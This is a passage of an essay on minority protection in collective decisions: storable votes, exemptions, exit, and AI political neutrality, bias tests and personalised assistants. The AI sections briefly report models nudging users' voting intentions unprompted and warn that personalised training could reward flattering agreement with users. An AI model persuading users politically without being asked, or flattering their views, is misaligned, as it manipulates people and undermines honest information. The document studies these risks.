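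### Saving votes for later

Storable votes are simpler, because saved votes keep their full weight. Suppose there are five decisions and everyone receives five votes to use as they like. The 20 libertarians could each put all five on tax and win by 100 to 80 if everyone else cast one vote per decision. But if the majority expected this, its members could each put two votes on tax and win by 160 to 100.

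In *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2008), Casella, Palfrey and Riezman studied this system for groups that would otherwise always lose. The minority can win occasionally by concentrating its votes on the issues it considers most important. In the experiments in their 2005 working paper, the minority won about as often as the theory predicted, and total welfare was either higher than under majority voting or only slightly lower. In another laboratory study, *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that people did not work out the best strategy but did spend more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, which was enough to bring total welfare close to the predicted level.

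In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez tested both systems by asking 647 Californians, recruited online, about four proposals for the state ballot. One would have required state police to check the immigration status of offenders and report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities. The others concerned bilingual teaching, teachers' tenure and public borrowing.

Participants first voted normally and divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each was to them. About half then received one bonus vote to add to any proposal. The rest chose between four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted 1.2 each, two weighted 1.5 each, or one weighted 2. This imitated quadratic voting, because people who chose fewer, heavier votes had less total weight.

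Neither system changed the result on any proposal, though the immigration proposal failed by only 124.6 to 124.4 with quadratic votes. A single result for each group shows little about how often a minority might win, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random electorates from each group's answers. On average across four assumptions about how people use their votes, a minority won at least one proposal in 35 per cent of the simulations with storable votes and 30 per cent of those with quadratic votes.

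Average welfare, measured by the importance points, was higher with storable and quadratic votes than under majority voting, but the differences were not statistically significant. Based on people's actual choices, storable votes recovered 29 per cent of the welfare that majority voting missed, and quadratic votes recovered 64 per cent. But in simulations where a minority won something, total welfare fell in 28 per cent of cases with storable votes and 36 per cent with quadratic votes. Some of these losses may come from people using their votes poorly. In the quadratic group, 40 per cent of people chose the single heavy vote, while the theory recommended it for only 24 per cent.

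These figures are better evidence about close contests than about permanent minorities. The two sides on immigration were almost equal in size, so a few bonus votes could reverse the result. If each person has one ordinary vote per proposal and one bonus vote, 20 people can cast at most 40 votes on a proposal, while 80 opponents who all vote will cast at least 80, so a united minority smaller than a third can never beat a united majority. The simulations also assumed that people's preferences were independent, which is not true of voters in a bloc.

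In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting, with 100 tokens each, to rank more than 100 spending bills. It helped them set priorities, but only Democrats took part, so this trial also did not test whether the method protects a party's opponents.

To use either method, a learning system would have to know how each person trades one subject off against another. This can't be learned from ordinary ratings, because a rater can object to every answer on every topic without giving anything up. The system would need to give people a limited budget, keep each person's choices together across topics, and carry forward any votes they had saved. It would also need a list of separate decisions that the majority could not redraw to suit itself.

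### Excusing people who object

An exemption lets the majority keep its rule but excuses people who object to it. The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in the United States, have been exempt from Social Security, the compulsory national scheme that pays for pensions and other benefits. They believe they have a religious duty to care for their own elderly and needy, and that taking part in the scheme would violate it.

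The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lee* (1982) sets out the conditions that Congress had attached. An applicant had to:

- work for himself, not for an employer;
- belong to a recognised religious sect and follow its established teachings;
- object on grounds of conscience to accepting insurance benefits, private as well as public;
- give up all his Social Security benefits.

The government also had to find that the sect made sufficient provision for its dependent members. In an earlier case, a court had refused the exemption to a follower of Sai Baba because the faith, though it opposed insurance, did not support its dependent members.

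Lee was an Amish farmer and carpenter who employed other Amish people. Between 1970 and 1977 he did not pay the employer's share of the tax or withhold his workers' share, and the tax authority billed him for more than $27,000. The exemption did not cover employers, so he argued that his constitutional right to practise his religion entitled him to one, and a lower court agreed.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that both paying the tax and receiving the benefits would violate Lee's faith, but it ruled against him. A state may limit religious liberty when doing so is essential to an overriding public interest, and the Court held that compulsory contributions were indispensable to Social Security's finances. It also found no principled difference between Lee's claim and objections to other taxes. If he were exempt, someone who thinks war is a sin could refuse to pay the part of her income tax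 that funds the military. The Court said the tax system "could not function" if religious groups could challenge taxes because of how the government spent them. It added that exempting an employer would impose his faith on his employees.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He thought extending the exemption to Lee would be simple and probably save money, because the Amish would give up more in benefits than they withheld in taxes. He worried instead that officials would have to judge the merits of different religions. He also warned that everyone would have a financial motive to join a favoured sect.

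Stevens was probably right about the Amish, and in 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employers and their Amish employees. But the same reasoning counts against exempting libertarians from redistribution. The Amish exemption costs little because the Amish who leave the scheme also give up its benefits. A well-paid libertarian who left a transfer scheme would keep much more than she gave up, and a well-paid egalitarian could do the same by pretending to be a libertarian.

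Requiring objectors to give the same amount to charity, much as in the donation contracts considered earlier, would remove the motive to pretend to object. It would do more for people who object to how the government spends their money than for people who object to being made to pay.

Egalitarians in a low-tax society have even less use for exemptions, because an exemption frees a person from a duty and they want other people to have a duty to contribute. They could ask the state to exempt hungry people from laws against taking food, but the food's owners would bear the loss. An exemption from rules that hinder shared ownership would help egalitarians pool their own money, but it would not require anyone else to contribute.

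A system that granted exemptions would therefore need to represent why a person objects, as well as how strongly. It would have to distinguish sincere objectors from opportunists, and taxpayers' choices alone would not be enough for this, since both groups would apply. It would also have to predict what the exemption would cost everyone else and check who would care for the objector's dependants. The Amish case was unusually easy because they had a public creed and already ran their own system of support.

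### Leaving to live under other rules

A society can also let people leave the group that made a rule, instead of exempting them from it. In the arrangement Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), anyone may found a community, join one that will accept them, or leave. A community may have rules that his minimal state could not impose, including full sharing of income, because its members chose to live under them. A central authority protects the right to leave and settles disputes between communities.

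Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, went further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictured society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration, each with its own way of life. The state's task is to keep the peace and let people associate and separate, not to make every island just, or even liberal.

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, gives a more practical argument for exit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants to decentralise government so that people can "vote with their feet" in a kind of market in governments. Moving gives a person more control than voting, because she gets the rules she chose, while a single vote almost never changes a national result. In discussing proposals for a smaller state, the same entry warns that large concentrations of private wealth can pressure small states. Small communities that compete for rich residents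 or employers could face similar pressure.

Children are a problem for all these schemes because they don't choose where they grow up. Nozick accepted that someone must make sure they learn about the alternatives, but this gives the central authority some say over how communities raise them. Kukathas was much less willing to allow such interference. Tolerant states face this conflict too. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court exempted the Amish from a law that kept children in school until 16. The decision helped the community preserve its way of life, but a child with less schooling may find it harder to leave.

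Leaving can also be very expensive for adults. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that former members of a Hutterite colony, a religious community that owns everything in common, had no claim to a share of its property. Kukathas argues that a person in such cases can be free to leave even if it costs her a great deal.

That answer is awkward for libertarians. If being able to leave is enough to show consent, even when leaving is hard, a state can tell anyone who objects to its taxes that she consented by not emigrating. Hale's worker, who could refuse a job only by going hungry, was free in the same sense. Egalitarians who think poverty leaves the worker with no real choice also can't treat a libertarian's failure to emigrate as agreement when moving would mean losing her job and her family.

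### The tax base

Exit can also defeat redistribution. Suppose the state taxes all income at 30 per cent and divides the revenue equally among the 20 people who earn 100 each and the 80 who earn 40 each. Total income is 5,200, so the tax raises 1,560 and everyone receives 15.6. The table shows what happens if higher earners leave and everyone else's earnings stay the same.

| Who leaves | Payment to each person who stays | Lower earner's final income | Higher earner's final income |
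|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.6 | 43.6 | 85.6 |
| 10 higher earners | 14 | 42 | 84 |
| All 20 higher earners | 12 | 40 | – |

After all 20 have left, each remaining person pays 12 in tax and receives 12 back, so the tax no longer redistributes anything. Exempting the 20 from the tax and cancelling the payments they receive would have the same effect, even if they stayed.

The threat of leaving may be enough to limit the tax. At a tax rate of t, each higher earner pays 100t and receives 52t, a net loss of 48t. If moving would cost her the equivalent of 10 a year, she will stay only while the rate is below about 21 per cent. The 80 then do best by setting the rate just under that level. Each of them gains about 2.5, compared with 3.6 at 30 per cent if nobody could leave.

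The threat to leave protects people according to their income, whatever their convictions. A rich opportunist can use it, but a rich egalitarian who would never leave can't, and a poor libertarian has no leverage at all. If 20 of the lower earners left, the payment to everyone else would rise from 15.6 to 16.5, so the others would have no financial reason to persuade them to stay. The rich player in DeepMind's investment game had similar leverage, because the others needed her contributions.

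Libertarians can reply that the 80 never had a right to the earnings of people who want to leave. Egalitarians can answer, as Murphy and Nagel would, that those earnings depended on public institutions. A charge on leaving could meet this objection. To keep the 80 from being worse off, the charge would have to be 14.4 a year for each of the 20, which is what the scheme cost them before. Leaving would then free the 20 from the society's other rules but not from its redistribution.

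### Egalitarians who leave a market society

Exit works differently for an egalitarian minority. Suppose the same 100 people live in a society with no redistribution, and 20 egalitarians form a community that shares all its income. Four of them earn 100 and 16 earn 40, so everyone in the community gets 52. The lower earners gain 12 each, and the higher earners each give up 48 because they believe in sharing. If those four change their minds and leave, the others go back to 40.

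The community would also attract people who want the money. If it admitted the other 64 lower earners, income per member would fall from 52 to about 43. To prevent this, it would have to turn lower earners away, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that everyone should have the same. The 16 higher earners who never joined would keep all their income.

Libertarians who leave a redistributive society can get most of what they want, as long as they can afford to move and somewhere will accept them. Egalitarians who leave a market society can establish equality among themselves, but they get no contributions from people outside their group. Nozick acknowledged that his framework was libertarian, though the communities within it need not be. An egalitarian who thinks justice is owed to everyone in the country can fairly object that accepting the framework means rejecting her main claim from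 the start.

A minority that lives in one region could govern itself without moving. Christiano thinks equal votes are most clearly just among people who have roughly equal stakes in their shared institutions. He accepts, with qualifications, that one state may contain several such groups. This could support self-government for an indigenous people with its own territory. The argument fits egalitarians and libertarians less well, because they usually live in the same towns and depend on the same employers.

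A system that let people leave a community would have to represent which decisions the community can make for itself and how each departure would affect those who stay. It would also have to estimate what each person, including children who have never seen anywhere else, would lose by leaving. Without that estimate, it could not tell whether a member stays because she likes the rules or because she would lose her home if she left.

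## Neutral answers and personalised assistants

Stored votes, exemptions and exit all soften a decision that somebody makes for everyone. An AI system might instead try not to take a side, either by giving everybody the same neutral answer about tax or by giving each user answers that fit her own views.

### Maximum equal approval

Refusing to discuss tax is one kind of neutrality, but it leaves people no better informed. Another would be to answer without changing anyone's mind. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking to language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, though nobody had told the models to persuade. Developers could train models to avoid this effect, but those models would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever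 the truth might change someone's vote.

Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a test called maximum equal approval. Researchers ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view alongside other views. The neutral answer is the one with the highest level of approval shared equally by all sides. Under a similar Wikipedia policy, the parties to a dispute need to agree only that an article describes their views fairly.

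Suppose 55 egalitarians and 20 libertarians read three answers to the question of whether the state should tax the rich more.

| Answer | Egalitarians who approve | Libertarians who approve | Total, out of 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for higher taxes | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Gives the best case for each side | 60% | 55% | 44 |
| Declines to discuss it | 40% | 40% | 30 |

Declining gets exactly equal approval from the two sides, but both prefer the answer that presents both cases. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore first discards any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the rest, it picks the answer with the smallest gap in approval. Here that is the answer with both cases, where the gap is 5 points instead of 50. A simple headcount would have favoured the argument for higher taxes,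 by 50 to 44. The balanced-approval test compares only how the two sides receive a model's answers, whereas *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) and similar studies measure the model's own position.

The libertarians have as much influence over the result as the egalitarians, who outnumber them almost three to one. But either side can also move the answer towards its own view by approving of less.

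Somebody has to decide which sides count, and Stray thinks testing more than three to five may be impractical. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that would guarantee a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With five sides, a group in the example society needs 20 members, so the libertarians just qualify, but they have no guarantee with four sides, when a group needs 25.

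An egalitarian might object that the rich already have more power, so treating the sides equally preserves their advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that the weaker side is often the smaller one, that the test helps the smaller side, and that people disagree about which side has the power. On tax, libertarians think the power lies with a majority that can take a minority's money, while egalitarians think it lies with a rich minority that can shape the law.

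### Why political quizzes mislead

Many researchers have measured models' politics by giving them quizzes. A popular one, the Political Compass, has an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. Libertarian here means opposed to state control of personal conduct. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored as economically left and socially libertarian. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the models favour redistribution and oppose state coercion in private life.

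The scores are hard to interpret, however, because a quiz forces the model to pick from a few fixed responses, while users ask open questions and get answers several paragraphs long. A model that has to tick "agree" or "disagree" on taxing the rich might set out the arguments on both sides if a user asked about it.

A score of zero on a political quiz is not necessarily neutral either. Suppose a quiz has five left-wing statements and five right-wing ones, and each "agree" moves the score one step in that statement's direction. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, the same as a thoughtful centrist. If the quiz writers replace two right-wing statements with left-wing ones, the same model scores four steps to the left.

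*Navigating the digital spectrum* anticipates this kind of problem in the smallest models, whose central scores might show only that they barely respond to what a statement means. It also anticipates that wording and language will affect the results. In its tests, telling models to act as centrists made little difference to their answers, which were already near the centre of the chart. This is hard to reconcile with a strong lean to the left.

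*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' votes with those of real parties. This makes the scores easier to interpret, since readers can see which party a model resembles. But agreeing with a particular party, or with the average member of parliament, does not make a model neutral.

### What each side thinks of the answers

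Stray and colleagues tested maximum equal approval on 7,434 Americans recruited online. They took 200 questions on 20 political issues, mostly from Reddit posts, and collected answers of about 150 words from five models. They also had GPT 5.4 write answers arguing for each side, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it.

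The issues included higher taxes on the wealthy, a basic income of $1,000 a month, a $15 minimum wage and government responsibility for health care. Others, such as the death penalty and police funding, concerned state force more directly. The table shows average approval across all 20 issues, on a scale from 0 (everyone strongly disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (everyone strongly agreed).

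| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, both cases | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals liked the ordinary answers of every model except Grok more than conservatives did. Grok was close to even overall, but only because its leans cancelled out. Liberals liked its answers on basic income more, and conservatives liked its answers on taxing the wealthy more. A ministry that checked only the average could buy a model with a clear slant on the subject the ministry cares about.

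These figures show who liked the answers, not which tax a model would recommend, but they fit earlier research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly see several popular models as left-leaning. Harrison (2025) reports that a small change to the instructions made many of those models more neutral and led more users to trust them.

The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, while no other kind of answer did so on more than 15 per cent. Each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answers than for answers that gave its own case alone. On some issues the drop was much larger, for example 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on moving police funds to social services. Some people objected to hearing from the other side at all, including one participant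 who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

The study also supports defining the sides separately for each issue. Views on labour unions and the death penalty hardly followed the general divide between liberals and conservatives. A libertarian who opposes both high taxes and harsh policing would side with conservatives on taxes and with liberals on policing, so a test that sorted people only into left and right would misplace her on one of the two.

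### How developers test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias. OpenAI describes "Seeking the Truth Together", a principle in its Model Spec, as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control.

OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which reproduces part of the announcement. Roughly a quarter concern the economy, work, public services or wellbeing, going by the shares in AiNews' *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the five faults that the test scores from 0 to 1:

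- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- giving the model's own political opinions
- covering one side better than the other
- refusing political questions unnecessarily

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on emotional ones. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this difference seemed smaller in GPT-5 than in earlier models.

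Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a slightly different aim, which is to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test uses pairs of prompts from opposite political sides. One user might ask for an essay on why a wealth tax is just, and another for one on why it is theft. A model fails if it writes the first with enthusiasm and fills the second with warnings.

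AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* reports that the evaluation used 1,350 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic conceding that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

In both tests, the company used one of its own models as the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts as a check, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

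Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for unclear methods, for considering only the American left and right, and for not asking people what they think of the answers. The first criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which published its methods. The lack of human judges is a more serious weakness, since a grading model may give the same score to a libertarian essay and its egalitarian counterpart even though a libertarian would find the first one weak.

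### The American rule for government purchases

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order setting two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025) restates them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, guidance from the White House budget office. Models must be truthful about facts and indicate uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

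The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask sellers for documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers, and may also ask for the results of bias tests. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May how to apply the guidance.

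The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a standard contract clause based on these principles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the June 2026 version with an earlier draft. The new version no longer names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It also requires the government to give a seller written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging it for removing a model.

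EPIC, an American privacy group, and its partners object that the government has not defined "ideological neutrality" and could judge models by its own benchmarks. An administration could then pressure developers to suit its politics. This should worry both egalitarians and libertarians, since neither can count on controlling the next administration.

Even read fairly, the rule would not settle what a finance ministry should put in its tax law. It would stop a seller from secretly instructing the model to prefer High tax, but officials could openly ask for a draft of High tax. It is less clear how the rule applies if the model picked up its preference from raters without anyone intending it.

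In *Position*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that complete political neutrality is neither possible nor always desirable, partly because people disagree about what it means. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) sets out eight ways to approximate it and calls for more research on which of them users value.

### Modelling each person separately

Personalisation stops looking for one answer that suits everyone. It uses the same ratings as ordinary training but records who gave each one. The pooled reward model for the example society predicted a 70 per cent chance that any given member would prefer Middle to Low tax. The correct figure for a libertarian is zero, which a model can learn when each rating is linked to its rater.

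Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, cite a 2022 study by Gordon and colleagues in which modelling individual raters recovered minority views that majority voting had lost. Ali and Zhao's team compared groups instead, asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

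Ali and colleagues then trained models on different parts of these data. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on every rating, including those that conflicted, reduced toxic language about 53 per cent more than training on only the majority rating. Some of the advantage may come from having more data, since a majority vote turns about three ratings into one.

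Group membership was a poor guide to an individual's views. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement on toxicity ratings was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. An assistant that treated every conservative alike would misjudge many of them. These experiments did not cover tax, but the spectator experiments suggest a similar problem, because a third of the Americans in one of them fit none of the three fairness views.

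### Flattery, isolation and wrong guesses

An assistant trained to please each user may learn to agree with her. OpenAI's test counts amplifying the user's view as a fault, but personalised training could reward it. In Stray and colleagues' study, one-sided answers raised approval by only about 0.06, so the incentive to give one may be small for any single answer. But nobody in the study used an assistant for months, and a company competing for users might still want the extra approval.

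One-sided answers can also isolate people from arguments they would have found useful. After reading one of Gemini's answers about the minimum wage, a participant wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before." In the example society, this isolation could destroy the compromise, Middle. If assistants that repeat the case for High tax lowered the egalitarians' score for Middle by a single point, Middle would lose its lead in the utilitarian sum.

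Stray accepts that companies may build assistants that take sides, but does not think that letting users choose between products removes the need for neutrality. No company can work out the right position in advance on every dispute its users will raise. Some models already give different answers to different groups, though nobody planned it. When a researcher asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, the answer depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

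Guessing a user's views is risky too. Suppose 18 of the 20 libertarians ask their assistants how to pay less tax, along with 10 of the 25 meritocrats and 11 of the 55 egalitarians. Libertarians are by far the most likely to ask, but they make up only 18 of the 39 people who do, so an assistant that treated everyone who asked as a libertarian would be wrong more than half the time.

Asking people for their views is safer than guessing them, but it may not be enough. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models' sentence completions leaned left even when the researchers supplied a political ideology. A conservative could tell an assistant built on such a model what she believes and still get a weak version of her own case.

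An assistant could reduce these risks by presenting both sides by default and arguing for one when the user asks. The user would then choose when to hear only one side, and the assistant would not need to guess her politics.

### One tax for everyone

If each of the 100 people in the example society had an assistant that argued for her favourite policy, they could all be happy with their answers but would still live under one tax.

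Models of individuals could still help with the shared decision by predicting more accurately what each person wants. Bakker and colleagues used such models to draft group statements, but still needed a formula to combine the predictions.

Neutral answers run into the same difficulty. The ministry's system could write a briefing that both egalitarians and libertarians call fair, but somebody would then have to choose a tax rate for the draft law. Choosing the midpoint between the two sides' proposals is not neutral. If one side asks for a top rate of 20 per cent and the other for 60, the midpoint is 40, and the second side can raise it to 50 by asking for 80.

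The ministry could apply maximum equal approval to the taxes themselves, using the utilities in the original table as approval scores. Middle would win, because egalitarians and libertarians are 5 points apart on it and 10 points apart on the other two. But the test would then be another aggregation rule, and it would give the same result as the worst-off rule. The egalitarians, who would have won a majority vote, could reasonably object to letting a method for writing fair summaries decide what people pay.

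Personalising the ministry's own system would be worse. An egalitarian official would get a draft of High tax and a libertarian colleague a draft of Low tax, so the public's tax could depend on which official was assigned the work. A system with its own slant might also influence the officials. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models divide social budgets in Spain and Germany, cites evidence that exposure to models' political preferences changes how people distribute money.
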